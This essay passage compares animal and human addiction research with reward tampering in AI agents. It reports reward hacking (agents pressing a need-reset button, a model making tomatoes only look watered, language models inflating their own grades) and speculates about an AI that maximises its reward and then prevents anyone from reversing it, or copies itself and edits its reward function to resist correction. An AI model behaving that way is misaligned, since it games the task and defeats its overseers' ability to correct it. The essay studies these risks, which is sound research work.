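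All the mice learned to do this, and soon used up their daily limit of 80 stimulations in less than an hour. After 12 days of training and three days with a lower limit, the experimenters added a punishment. Every third stimulation now came with a mild half-second shock to the feet, and a new cue warned the mice about it. Other mice went through the same procedure for cocaine or sugar water. By the fourth day of punishment, almost every mouse had either carried on much as before or nearly given up:

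| Reward | Mice | Carried on (rewards fell by less than 20%) | Gave up (fell by more than 80%) | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine stimulation | 34 | 23 (68%) | 10 | 1 |
| Cocaine | 22 | 5 (23%) | 16 | 1 |
| Sugar water | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |

The groups are small, so the true proportion for cocaine, which was 5 of 22 mice here, could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 45%. Even so, the difference between cocaine and the laser is large.

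The persistent mice did not appear to feel less pain or want the laser more. Pascoli and colleagues found that these mice pulled their tails out of hot water just as quickly as the others, and had not worked significantly harder for the laser in an earlier test. The one warning sign was that, by the end of training, the mice that would later persist were more impatient, pressing the lever more during the five-second wait for the laser, when pressing had no effect. This difference was absent at first, so it may have developed with experience.

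"Compulsive" may be too strong a word for some of these mice. The shock was mild and came with only one stimulation in three, so a mouse that tolerates it may value the laser more than it dislikes the shock. The mice working for sugar had plenty of other food, so they were giving up only a treat. Hungry mice might well have persisted too. The experiment still shows that stimulating dopamine neurons can be rewarding enough for mice to tolerate shocks to get it, and that mice differ a lot in whether they will.

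Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, found that mice did not slow down as they received more stimulation, although they do slow down as they receive more food. When the experimenters changed the number of presses needed, the mice adjusted how fast they pressed, as if they were trying to keep the stimulation at a certain rate. In *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons* by Ilango, Kesner and colleagues (2014), mice quickly reduced their responding when the laser stopped working.

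Pascoli's team put trained mice back in the box after 30 days without the laser. The mice pressed the lever eagerly again, although it now switched on only the cue light. Even after an animal learns that a reward has gone, the reward's cues may still prompt the animal to seek it a month later.

### The difference between the mice

Pascoli and colleagues found that the mice that persisted had more excitable neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps to compare the values of options. Shocks alone did not cause this, because mice that received the same number of shocks without choosing them did not show it.

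They then used a drug to quieten these neurons in 16 mice, and only five persisted. Six days later they repeated the test without the drug, and 14 persisted. The drug test always came first, so some of the increase could be due to the mice getting used to the shocks. But the 31% that persisted with the drug was also well below the 68% in the original group.

In 2018 the same laboratory traced the effect to connections from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum, which helps select actions. NCCR-Synapsy's *Drugs of abuse*, a summary from the research programme behind the study, reports that 60% of the mice persisted and 40% stopped. The connection was more active in those that persisted. The researchers could make a mouse that had stopped become compulsive by strengthening the connection, and make a compulsive mouse stop by weakening it. *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in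 dorsal striatum* (Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues, 2022) reports similarly strengthened connections in mice that kept taking cocaine despite the risk of a shock.

All the mice in the 2018 study were genetically identical, and the researchers don't know why their brains came to differ.

It is also unclear how well this circuit explains human addiction. *The transition to compulsion in addiction*, a review by addiction researchers including Christian Lüscher, who leads the Geneva laboratory, contrasts it with evidence for nearly the opposite view. In the laser experiments, part of the cortex seems to drive the behaviour more strongly. Many studies of drug users, and of animals with longer histories of drug use, suggest instead that habits take over as the prefrontal cortex loses control. The review suggests that seeking a drug and taking it may involve different processes. The laser experiments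 involve little seeking, because a mouse only has to press a lever three times to receive the laser.

A newer paper, *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), points to another part of the brain, a midbrain region that helps animals detect threats and escape from them. This region responded less to the shock in mice that persisted despite it, although they were no less sensitive to pain. When the researchers quietened the region, the number of mice that persisted rose from 6 to 16 of 20. When they activated it in another group, the number fell from 12 to 7 of 24. That fall could be due to chance, though the persistent mice did take significantly fewer stimulations.

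If Yang's team is right, a mouse can persist despite punishment because it gives the punishment too little weight, even if it values the reward no more than usual. The orbitofrontal and midbrain results need not conflict, since either too much drive or too little deterrence could produce the same behaviour.

### Cocaine's built-in brake

Far fewer mice would take shocks for cocaine than for a laser aimed at their dopamine neurons. Li, Simmler and colleagues found a reason in *Synaptic mechanism underlying serotonin modulation of transition to cocaine addiction*. Cocaine raises serotonin, another chemical messenger, as well as dopamine. Lüscher describes the serotonin effect as a natural brake that works four times out of five. The researchers bred mice in which cocaine could not affect serotonin, and these mice became compulsive more often. The University of Geneva gives the figure as 60%,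 the same as for mice using the laser. When the researchers raised serotonin in the laser mice, the rate fell to 20%.

So a drug's side effects can protect its users. The 20% figure for cocaine is too optimistic a guide to what happens when an agent gains control of its reward signal, because the laser is closer to direct access and about three times as many mice became compulsive with it.

### Something better to do

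The mice in these experiments had little besides a lever, and alternatives can make a large difference. In a 2007 experiment by Magalie Lenoir and others in Serge Ahmed's laboratory, 94% of rats preferred a drink sweetened with saccharin to cocaine. The preference persisted at larger doses of cocaine and in rats that had been taking increasing amounts of it. In 2010 the same laboratory reported that fewer than 15% of even the heaviest past users kept choosing cocaine when they were hungry and could have sugar instead.

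The comparison was not entirely fair, because a rat tastes saccharin at once, while an injected drug takes some seconds to reach the brain and have its full effect. Ahmed's laboratory itself concluded in 2021 that this delay explains much of the preference for saccharin. That makes the result less reassuring, since rats might have preferred a faster drug to saccharin. The delay explanation also fits Pascoli's team's observation that laser stimulation, which acts faster than any drug, made more mice compulsive than cocaine did.

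Company can also keep rats from taking drugs. In 2018 Marco Venniro and colleagues trained rats to take methamphetamine or heroin, then let them choose between an infusion and opening a door to spend a short time with another rat. The rats overwhelmingly chose the other rat. They did so at different doses, after different periods of abstinence, and even when they had scored high on tests of addiction-like behaviour. The result did not depend on whether the rats lived alone, which suggests that loneliness was not the reason. The preference weakened when the experimenters delayed the meeting or punished the rats for choosing it.

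Eric Augier and colleagues found in 2018 that about 15% of rats kept choosing alcohol even when offered a sweet drink instead. These rats had less of a protein that clears an inhibitory chemical from the central amygdala, and reducing the protein in other rats made them choose alcohol too. In both species, a difference in brain chemistry or wiring can determine which animals persist, and experimenters can create that difference.

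### How many people become addicted

Surveys give a similar picture for people. In 1994 James Anthony and colleagues published estimates from interviews with Americans aged 15 to 54, and in 2011 Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used a larger and newer survey to estimate the chance that a user would become dependent at some point in life:

| Drug | Users ever dependent, Anthony and colleagues | Lifetime risk for users, Lopez-Quintero and colleagues |
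|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or nicotine | 32% | 68% |
| Heroin | 23% | not estimated |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% |

The tobacco figures differ so much partly because the surveys defined users differently. The 1994 figure includes people who had tried only a few cigarettes, whereas the later survey counted people as smokers only if they had smoked at least 100. The definition matters for all the figures, because many people try a drug once and never return to it, and the risk for regular users is higher. Household surveys also miss many people who are homeless, in prison or dead, which would tend to make heroin in particular look safer than it is.

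University of Geneva's *How serotonin curbs cocaine addiction* gives rough estimates of 20% for cocaine and 30% for opiates, in line with the surveys. The 20% for human cocaine users is close to the 23% for Pascoli's mice, but this may be a coincidence, because the human figure is the share of users who meet a list of clinical criteria, while the mouse figure is the share that tolerated a particular shock. A stronger shock would presumably have given a lower percentage.

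Addiction also depends on where people are. When American soldiers came home from Vietnam in 1971, the sociologist Lee Robins arranged interviews with about 900 of them. Almost half had tried heroin or opium in Vietnam, where it was cheap and easy to get, and about a fifth had become addicted. Of the addicted soldiers, only about 5% became addicted again within a year of coming home, and 12% within three years. About half used heroin again, so avoiding the drug does not fully explain why so few became addicted again.

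Robins's study is good evidence that heroin addiction need not be permanent, but we can't tell from it which change helped. The men left a war, a cheap supply and the cues they associated with the drug, and they returned to families and jobs. The army also tested soldiers' urine before letting them go home, which gave them a strong reason to stop. Most had smoked the drug rather than injecting it. People who become addicted at home and stay there have none of these advantages, and relapse is much more common among patients treated for heroin addiction.

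Medicines can also affect addiction, even when a person's surroundings stay the same. In 2025 Christian Hendershot and colleagues reported a nine-week trial of semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, in 48 adults with alcohol use disorder. Those who got semaglutide drank less than the placebo group when the researchers offered them alcohol in a laboratory. At home they had fewer drinks on the days when they drank and reported less craving, but they drank on about as many days as the placebo group. The trial was small and short, and the participants weren't seeking treatment. Semaglutide imitates a hormone that helps people feel full, so a signal that normally limits eating may also limit drinking, at least a little.

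### An AI that can reach its own code

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard compares the lever in Olds and Milner's rat experiments to the "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent control what it observes, including its reward. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued in 2011 that reinforcement learning agents would choose to use such a box. Hibbard calls the analogy precise, though he thinks agents with a different kind of goal could avoid the problem. The animal experiments suggest that certain conditions affect how likely direct access to reward is to take over behaviour, and several of these conditions would be different for a machine.

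The rats could find the stimulation very easily because Olds put the pedal in front of the only opening in the box, where a rat that looked out would step on it. An AI that could change its reward with one obvious command would be in a similar position. If it instead needed six correct commands in a row, with ten to choose from each time, an agent choosing at random would succeed once in a million attempts and might never learn that the option existed. But an agent that can read its own code doesn't have to rely on luck, so this protection weakens as agents become more capable.

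Delay protects some agents more than others. Suppose honest work pays 0.8 per step, while tampering takes *k* steps of unpaid preparation and then pays 1 per step forever. With a discount factor γ, the work is worth 0.8/(1 − γ) and the tampering γ^*k*/(1 − γ), so tampering is better whenever

γ^*k* > 0.8

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the agent will accept two steps of preparation for a hack but not three. With γ = 0.99, it will accept 22. A delay of a few seconds may have been enough to turn rats away from cocaine, but developers who want an agent to carry out long projects have to give it a high γ, which also makes it willing to wait longer for a hack.

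Alternatives may not help an AI as saccharin and company helped the rats. Those rats chose the sweet drink because they valued it more than the drug. If tampering already gives an AI the highest reward its program allows, no intended task can give it more. Need-based rewards could help if the agent can fake only its inputs. An agent that faked food, for example, would soon register itself as full, and more fake food would bring no reward. Need-based rewards would not help if the agent could write the final reward directly, much as hunger did not affect lever pressing at some of Olds's electrode sites.

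Punishment has a similar weakness. A mouse can't switch off the shock that comes with the laser, but an AI agent that can edit its reward function can delete the penalty for tampering if that penalty is only a negative number in the function. A deterrent would have to come from something the agent can't edit, such as a separate system that shuts off access.

A machine might also behave less like an addict once it had gained control of its reward. Olds's rats had to press again every half second, which left little time for anything else. An AI might need to make only one change, setting its reward to the maximum whatever it does. From then on, reward would give it no reason to prefer one action to another. A simple learner might act aimlessly, while one that planned ahead might work to prevent anyone from changing the setting back. An AI that did this could be much more dangerous than a compulsive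 rat, even if it spent no time stimulating itself.

Individual differences are harder to predict. Copies of a finished AI model start out identical, so if one copy tends to tamper in some situation, the others probably will too. A company running a million copies couldn't expect 80% of them to resist, as it might expect of people who use cocaine. But the Geneva mice split into two groups after the same training, even though they were genetically identical. Agents that keep learning could diverge in the same way, so a developer would have to test them again after they had gained experience, in situations where they could tamper.

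## Tests on artificial agents given drug-like or need-based rewards

Researchers can test an artificial agent more thoroughly than a mouse. They can rerun an experiment with one part of the agent changed, and in a simple world they can calculate the best possible behaviour and compare it with what the agent did. This helps them tell whether a failure came from the reward function, the way the agent learned or its access to the reward signal. The most informative results come from agents with homeostatic rewards. When these agents had a button that reset their needs, they almost never learned to do their task, although the task would have brought them about twice as much reward.

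### A reward with a ceiling

The usual mathematical form of homeostatic reward comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. Each need, such as water or body temperature, has a set point. The drive *D* measures how far the agent is from its set points, and the reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls:

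*r* = *D*(*h*) − *D*(*h*′)

Here *h* is the state of the agent's needs before the step and *h*′ is their state after it. Suppose the drive is the square of the agent's shortage of water. An agent that is 3 units short has a drive of 9. Drinking one unit lowers the drive to 4 and earns a reward of 5. The next unit earns 3 and the one after that earns 1. A fourth unit earns −1, because the agent then has too much water.

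The rewards in an episode can't add up to more than the drive at the start. If the drive goes from *D*₀ to *D*₁ and so on until *D*_T, the total is

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + (*D*₁ − *D*₂) + … + (*D*_T−1 − *D*_T) = *D*₀ − *D*_T

The middle terms cancel, and *D*_T can't be negative, so the total is at most *D*₀. An agent can't increase its total reward by letting itself get thirsty again, because it loses as much reward when its thirst rises as it gains when its thirst falls. If every drink earned a fixed bonus, the total would have no such limit.

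The ceiling also holds when later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ, the total becomes

*D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + … + γ^(*T*−2)*D*_T−1) − γ^(*T*−1)*D*_T

and everything after *D*₀ can only lower it. The middle part gives the agent a reason to keep its drive low throughout. Without discounting, an agent could come close to dying of thirst at no cost, provided that it drank before the end. Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent with discounting earns the most reward by staying as close as possible to its set points over time.

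All of this assumes that the reward function measures needs correctly, but the brain's may not. A drink takes time to reach the blood, so Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste to estimate how much a drink or meal will help. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that put the same amount directly into their stomachs.

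An agent's estimate of how much food it is getting can be wrong, and they use this to explain the appeal of saccharin, a sweetener without calories. Suppose each sip tastes like one unit of food but contains none. An agent that is one unit short earns a reward of 1 for every sip and stays one unit short, so it can keep collecting reward without limit. Its total reward would be limited again if it learned to correct its estimate. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) allows for this kind of learning.

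Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a bonus for very tasty food, which the agent gets regardless of hunger. If drive is the square of the distance from the set point and the bonus is 5 per unit, an agent at its set point would get a reward of 4 for the first extra unit, 2 for the second and 0 for the third, so it would overeat by two units and stop. Their simulated agents also settled somewhat above the set point.

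Drugs may also move the set point. In experiments like those behind Dezfouli's model, rats with long daily access to cocaine came to need stronger brain stimulation. *The dark side of emotion* reports that this change came before the rats increased their cocaine use and did not wear off between sessions. If each dose raises the set point, and the reward function doesn't subtract anything for the rise, each dose can relieve a shortage that the previous one created. Yoshida and colleagues mention a model of cocaine addiction that extends homeostatic reward with a moving set point.

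### A button that resets every need

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Chase Metoyer used puzzles in small grid worlds to test whether the ceiling protects an agent in practice. In DoorKey, an agent had 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it had 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. An agent that succeeded earned a reward of up to 1, which shrank the longer it took.

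The agents also had three simulated needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5, grew a little with every step and fell when the agent satisfied it. The drive was the sum of the squares of the needs, so it started at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and no agent could earn more than that from its needs in one episode.

With only the task reward, 11 of 20 agents learned DoorKey. All 20 learned it when a reward based on slowly growing needs was added, probably because they then also received rewards for picking up the key and opening the door on the way to the goal.

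Metoyer then changed an action that had previously done nothing so that it set all three needs to zero. Pressing this button gave the usual reward for the fall in drive, though the agent had done nothing to earn it. Each agent trained for two million steps with PPO, a widely used actor-critic method. Some runs used normalisation, which rescales the learning signal in each small batch of experience.

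| Task | Growth of needs | Normalisation | Solved without button | Solved with button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | slow | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | slow | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | fast | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | fast | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | slow | on | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey, this makes 71 of 80 without the button and 2 of 80 with it.

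The trained agents were not maximising their reward. They earned only about 0.7, and an agent that fails the task can earn at most 0.75, however often it presses. Metoyer computed the shortest solution to each of 200 DoorKey layouts, and the median was 17 steps. An agent that pressed the button once and then walked to the goal would get 0.75 for the press and about 0.82 for the goal after discounting, or roughly 1.57 in total, less a small amount for the growth of its needs. Even in the worst layout, the best path Metoyer found earned 1.462.

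These calculations assume that the agent can see the whole grid, but the real agents saw only a 7 × 7 area. Most of the agents without the button still solved the puzzle with the same limited view.

### Failed learning or craving

Most of the agents ended up behaving almost at random rather than pressing the button obsessively. An agent choosing randomly among seven actions would press it on 14% of steps. Depending on normalisation, the trained agents pressed it on 6% or 10% of steps when needs grew slowly, and on 27% or 19% when needs grew fast. The agents picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six.

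Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. A random agent presses the button about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps its needs low and probably earns it nearly all of the 0.75. It therefore has little more to gain from satisfying its needs, so they no longer guide it towards the key and the door. The agent could still learn from the reward for reaching the goal, but it rarely gets there, and this occasional reward may be lost among the frequent small ones for pressing.

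The training records fit this account. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at some point, usually quite early. But of the 77 that reached it and still failed in the end, only seven had ever begun to learn the task, and the other 70 had presumably reached the goal by chance. A comparable human might be someone who snacks all day and never gets hungry enough to learn to cook.

The button did attract the agents at first. With fast-growing needs and normalisation, they typically pressed it on 71% of steps a tenth of the way through training. They later pressed it much less, whereas we would expect a compulsion to persist or get worse. Metoyer used only one setting for the small bonus that PPO gives for varied behaviour. This bonus might have kept the agents close to random once they had little else to learn from, so a different setting could give a different result.

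A small charge for pressing the button solved the problem in DoorKey, with slow growth and normalisation:

| Cost per press | Agents that solved the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

With a penalty of 0.1 per press, a random agent would lose about 9 per episode, far more than it could gain. A skilled agent would also have little reason to press, because solving the task already relieves most of its needs. In a simplified version of the puzzle with slow growth, Metoyer calculated that the button added only 0.012 to the best achievable total.

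The agents' response to the charge is good evidence against compulsion, although the charge worked partly because the button reset only their needs and could not cancel the charge. In simulations by Dezfouli's group, by contrast, agents with a long history of drug use accepted a severe shock to get the drug.

### Predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before the main rounds of experiments, though the only evidence for the timing is his own statement. Nine of his 23 hypotheses were wrong or unsupported. For example, he expected that with a penalty of 0.1, 17 of 20 agents would still press the button regularly and only three would solve the task. Instead, seven still pressed it at least once per episode on average, and all 20 solved the task.

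Several other failed predictions concerned what Metoyer calls farming. Even without the button, some DoorKey agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again, because each pick-up relieved the need to pick things up. No agent did this when needs grew slowly, but 9 of 20 did when needs grew faster, and 18 of 20 did when they grew faster still.

Farming worked poorly. The farmers kept one need low while the other two stayed close to their maximum. At the fastest growth rate, they lost between 1.3 and 1.5 per episode on their needs and didn't solve the puzzle either. This seems more like addiction than the button pressing does, since the agents pursued one kind of relief at the expense of their other needs and the puzzle.

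Agents farmed about as often when Metoyer started them in the same room as the goal early in training (10 of 20) as when he did not (9 of 20). This counts against his idea that agents might start farming because they had not yet found the goal. He also developed a formula to predict farming from the discount factor, the size of the reward and the growth rate of needs. Changing the growth rate had the predicted effect, but changing the other two did not.

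Turning off normalisation eliminated farming in all 60 runs. He had expected that, without normalisation, larger need rewards would produce more farming. The reward function was the same with and without normalisation, so the farming must have depended on how the agents learned.

Turning off normalisation did not help when Metoyer instead gave a fixed bonus for every pick-up, regardless of need. All 20 agents farmed the bonus, picking up the key about 297 times per episode and collecting about 77 in bonuses. Repeating the action brought far more reward than solving the puzzle, so the agents had correctly learned a badly designed reward.

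Farming did not last in KeyCorridor, although Metoyer had predicted it in 12 of 20 runs at the fastest growth rate. For a time, those agents picked up the key as many as 28 times per episode, but all stopped and solved the task. KeyCorridor turned out to be an easier puzzle, which may be why they stopped.

### Drug seeds in Snake

Behzadan and colleagues made an early attempt to produce addiction in an artificial agent, using the video game Snake. The snake moved around an 8 × 8 grid and got 20 points for each healthy seed, which also made it one square longer. The game ended if the snake ran into a wall or itself, so a longer snake was harder to keep alive. They added a "drug" that gave more points immediately but made the snake grow faster. In one experiment the drug was worth 30 points and added four squares, and in another it was worth 120 points and added eight.

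Behzadan and colleagues counted an agent as addicted if it chose the drug's immediate reward even though this reduced its total score. The snake started four squares long and could grow by 60 more. Filling the grid by eating healthy seeds would earn 1,200 points, while filling it by eating the stronger drug would earn about 900.

The agents scored worse than agents in a game where the drug had no effect. But they ate drugs and healthy seeds in roughly equal numbers, as they would if they ate whatever was closest. Their lower scores could also have come from controlling a longer snake.

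The stronger drug did not meet the researchers' own condition for guaranteeing addiction. If a drug is worth *k* times as much as a seed, the condition is

(*k* − 1)/γ > 60

With *k* = 6 and γ = 0.9, the left side is only about 5.6. *k* would have to exceed 55 to meet the condition. Another condition requires the drug to add more than *k* squares, so a single dose would nearly fill the grid. Addiction could still occur if these conditions aren't met, but the experiment is weak evidence for it.

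Another possible explanation is that the agents heavily discounted future rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a seed 20 steps away counts for only about 12% of its points. Behzadan and colleagues judged the agents by their total score, but trained them to give most weight to rewards from the next few moves. An agent that took the drug might therefore have been acting as it was trained to, much like the users in the economists' theory of rational addiction.

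### Language models

Africa and Ting trained language models whose own grades set their reward, so giving themselves top marks was the best way to earn it. To measure how much the reward mattered, they also trained models that graded themselves but got their reward from an outside measure. On summarisation, these models still overestimated their accuracy by about 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.92 for the models whose grades set the reward.

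So the reward explains roughly 0.37 of the gap, and ordinary overconfidence may explain much of the rest. The outside measure was also strict. It scored a summary by how many words it shared with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words would get a low score.

The gap was only about 0.20 when the task was to say whether a film review was positive. Africa and Ting suspect that unclear tasks like summarisation encourage cheating. A simpler explanation is that a model that always gives itself full marks has a gap of 1 minus its accuracy, so the gap can't be large on a task it usually gets right.

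In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), Çağatan and Zhao tested language models on text versions of the puzzles in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In one puzzle, Whisky Gold, drinking whisky gives a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random. All four models scored near or above the estimated maximum. This suggests that whisky did not stop them from reaching the goal, though the scores don't show how often they drank it. The puzzle is also a poor model of addiction, because drinking whisky doesn't make the agent seek more whisky.

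In another puzzle, the agent should water tomatoes but can use a bucket that makes them all look watered. GPT-5-mini scored about 13 on the visible reward and 3 on the real one. It is unclear whether the model was trying to cheat, because nobody had told the models what the puzzles rewarded. In a test of whether agents resist being switched off, Çağatan and Zhao found that one model did well only because it mistook the off switch for something to collect.

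Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models directly on some of the puzzles. In a boat race, the models learned to move back and forth over one arrow, collecting its reward without completing laps. The researchers attribute this to too little exploration, but the way the reward was designed may be a bigger cause. The trained models earned about 22 by going back and forth, while an untrained model that completed laps earned about 24 in a 50-step race. If the trained models' races were equally long, the reward gave them almost no reason to prefer laps.

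Another puzzle produced a clearer failure of learning. The agent had to cross an island without falling into the water, and lost a point for every step. Several of the smaller models learned to walk straight into the water, which lost fewer points than wandering around, although reaching the goal would have scored much higher. A larger model found the goal in one run but not reliably.

Language models can also show addiction-like behaviour without any brain-like reward. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had models gamble and looked for patterns that clinicians associate with gambling problems. The models took more risks when they could choose their bet sizes or set their own profit targets. Setting a target roughly doubled how often they went bankrupt, and they tended to change the target as they played. Perhaps they picked up these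 habits from human writing. A developer who saw similar behaviour in a language model with brain-like rewards couldn't assume the rewards had caused it.

### What small worlds can show

Metoyer could prove that his agents were missing out on reward because the puzzles were small enough for a computer to find good solutions. Nobody can do this for a person using cocaine or for a large AI system in the real world. His results disprove the idea that a reward is safe whenever its total is capped. But we can't use the failure of 78 out of 80 agents to estimate how often a more capable system would fail, because an agent that planned ahead might notice that it could press the button once and then solve the puzzle.

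The agents' needs also had no effect on anything except reward. An agent with all its needs at their maximum could move as well as ever, whereas a starving animal gets weaker. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes a more realistic design in which neglecting a need makes it harder for the agent to look after itself. If such an agent reset its hunger gauge without eating, it would eventually be unable to find food. It might learn not to tamper with the gauge if it survived long enough. Yoshida and colleagues report that researchers have used homeostatic rewards in robots and in simulated bodies, some of which learned to move because they had to find food.

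The biggest gap is that none of these agents had the mechanisms that neuroscientists blame for addiction. Their prediction errors lacked the surge in Redish's model that learning can't cancel, and they had no separate 'wanting' system that could become more sensitive with use. A better test would add one of these mechanisms to Metoyer's agents and let them use the button for different lengths of time before introducing the charge. If a charge of 0.1 stopped new users but not long-term ones, the agents would have something much closer to an addiction.

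## Why an agent may decline a reward it could take

Metoyer's agents found their button by chance, because untrained agents press everything. People explore more selectively. Most people have never tried cocaine, although many believe it would feel extraordinary. Steven Byrnes uses himself as an example to explain why this belief does so little to make people try it. His explanation would also apply to an AI system that learned its values the way he thinks the brain does.

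### Credit goes to experience

Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but he feels almost nothing when he imagines taking it. In his theory, his model of the world contains the fact that cocaine is intensely rewarding, but a plan's appeal comes from his thought assessors. These circuits learn to predict rewards and other innate reactions, and they have had no experience of cocaine.

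The assessors learn by credit assignment, the process that decides which thoughts become more attractive after an unexpected reward. Byrnes's first approximation is that the credit goes to whatever the person is thinking about at that moment. For cocaine, this would work as follows:

1. Someone who has never taken the drug thinks about taking it. The assessors predict nothing much, so the idea has little appeal.
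2. The person takes it anyway, perhaps because their friends are taking it. The reward is far larger than the assessors predicted.
3. The error raises the value of the thoughts that were active at the time, such as the drug itself and the plan of taking it.
4. The next time the idea comes up, the assessors predict a large reward and the plan is attractive.

Someone who only reads about cocaine never gets past the first step. They may know that their gut feeling underestimates the reward, but knowing this doesn't correct the feeling.

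Credit assignment can go wrong. Byrnes repeats a story about the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date, thought she had found true love, and turned out to be coming down with flu. Credit assignment also seems to have built-in biases. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock and to feel sick at a taste that comes before vomiting, but they don't easily learn to link a taste with a shock or a sound with vomiting.

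One man's introspection is weak evidence, and everyone who uses cocaine first chose to try it without any experience of it. Byrnes could say that they acted on other values, such as curiosity or a wish to fit in. That is plausible, but a theory that can explain both trying cocaine and declining it is hard to test. The salt-starved rats are also a partial exception, since they pursued salt they had only ever found disgusting, possibly because the brain has innate circuits for salt. It presumably has none for cocaine.

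### Keeping a reward away

Some people go further than declining a reward and take medicine against their addiction. Drinkers may take disulfiram, and opioid users may take naltrexone, which blocks the receptors that opioids act on, so a dose of heroin has much less effect. In both cases, people act on their present values to change how their reward system will respond later.

Byrnes avoids cigarettes for a similar reason. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he uses the term "deliberate incomplete exploration" for cases where an agent stays out of a situation because it expects the rewards there to change what it wants. A programmer should welcome this if the agent already has good values, but if its values are bad, the same behavior would keep them from being corrected.

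An AI could also use methods that people don't have, such as setting its own learning rate to zero or building a successor with different learning code. The reward function might not be able to prevent this, because it responds only to what has already happened. As Byrnes points out in *Reward Function Design*, a punishment comes too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or edited its reward function.

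He expects capable agents to resist changes to their values by default. He gives the example of a man who is years into a nuclear disarmament project when someone offers him a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. The man refuses because he wants the project to succeed. But people don't resist every change. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes says he wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children.

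This kind of protection works best before the first dose. Afterwards, the assessors have learned how rewarding the drug is, and the person has to rely on competing values, such as wanting to keep a job. If Robinson and Berridge are right, 'wanting' can also override an accurate judgement that the drug isn't worth it. Disulfiram and naltrexone are useful because people can take them when the craving is weak.

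### Weak and strong wireheading drives

Byrnes distinguishes between weak and strong forms of a wireheading drive, which is a desire for reward for its own sake. An agent with the weak form prefers more reward, other things being equal, while an agent with the strong form cares about nothing else. If the human equivalent is the desire to feel good, almost everyone has the weak form but almost nobody has the strong one.

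He gives three reasons to expect the weak drive, or none, in an agent that learns as people do:

- **Timing.** Credit may go mainly to thoughts that come slightly before the reward. The thought of the reward signal itself would tend to come too late.
- **Finders keepers.** A child learns that eating sweets predicts a reward. Years later, the child learns that certain signals in the brain predict the same reward. By then the idea of sweets already predicts it, so there is no error and no credit left for the idea of brain signals. This is the blocking effect that Kamin found in animals.
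- **Priors.** The brain may prefer to give credit to simple things it can see or taste, rather than to abstract ideas such as a reward signal.

The finders-keepers argument depends on ordinary prediction errors. In Redish's original model, a drug produces a positive error however well the agent predicts it, so there would always be credit left to assign. Some could go to the idea of the reward signal, and a weak drive might grow stronger with every dose. The cocaine experiments count against this, because blocking still occurred in those rats.

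The argument also depends on the order in which an agent learns things. Children like sweets long before they hear of dopamine, but a large language model has read about reward functions, and about AI systems that cheat to increase their reward, before its reinforcement learning begins. That training can therefore reinforce the model's thoughts about reward from the start.

### Whether learners aim at reward

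Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's delusion box, the imaginary device that would let an agent choose its own observations, is an argument that capable learners will wirehead. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, make the same argument about chess. Their agent gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, and chooses the action *a* with the highest expected reward:

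*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) *B*(*r* | *s*) *r*

*B*(*s* | *a*) is the agent's estimate of the probability that the action leads to state *s*. *B*(*r* | *s*) is its estimate of the probability that it then observes reward *r*. The sum covers all states and rewards. If the agent expects to win 90% of its games and lose the rest, playing is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Making its sensor report a win every time is worth 1. The formula does not refer to chess, so the agent will tamper with the sensor once it is clever enough to see how.

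In a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target", the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that an agent trained with rewards need not seek reward. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot's network was doing at the time, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button, because the robot wasn't thinking about it. When the robot later realises that it could press the button itself, it can also foresee that doing so would train it to press the button instead of picking up rubbish. It wants the rubbish in the bin, so it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks most people decline to wirehead (stimulate their brain's reward system directly) for the same reason.

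Proofs that some learning algorithms end up maximising reward assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. Turner argues that such an agent would cross the world to take cocaine if the drug were rewarding enough, and that a real robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

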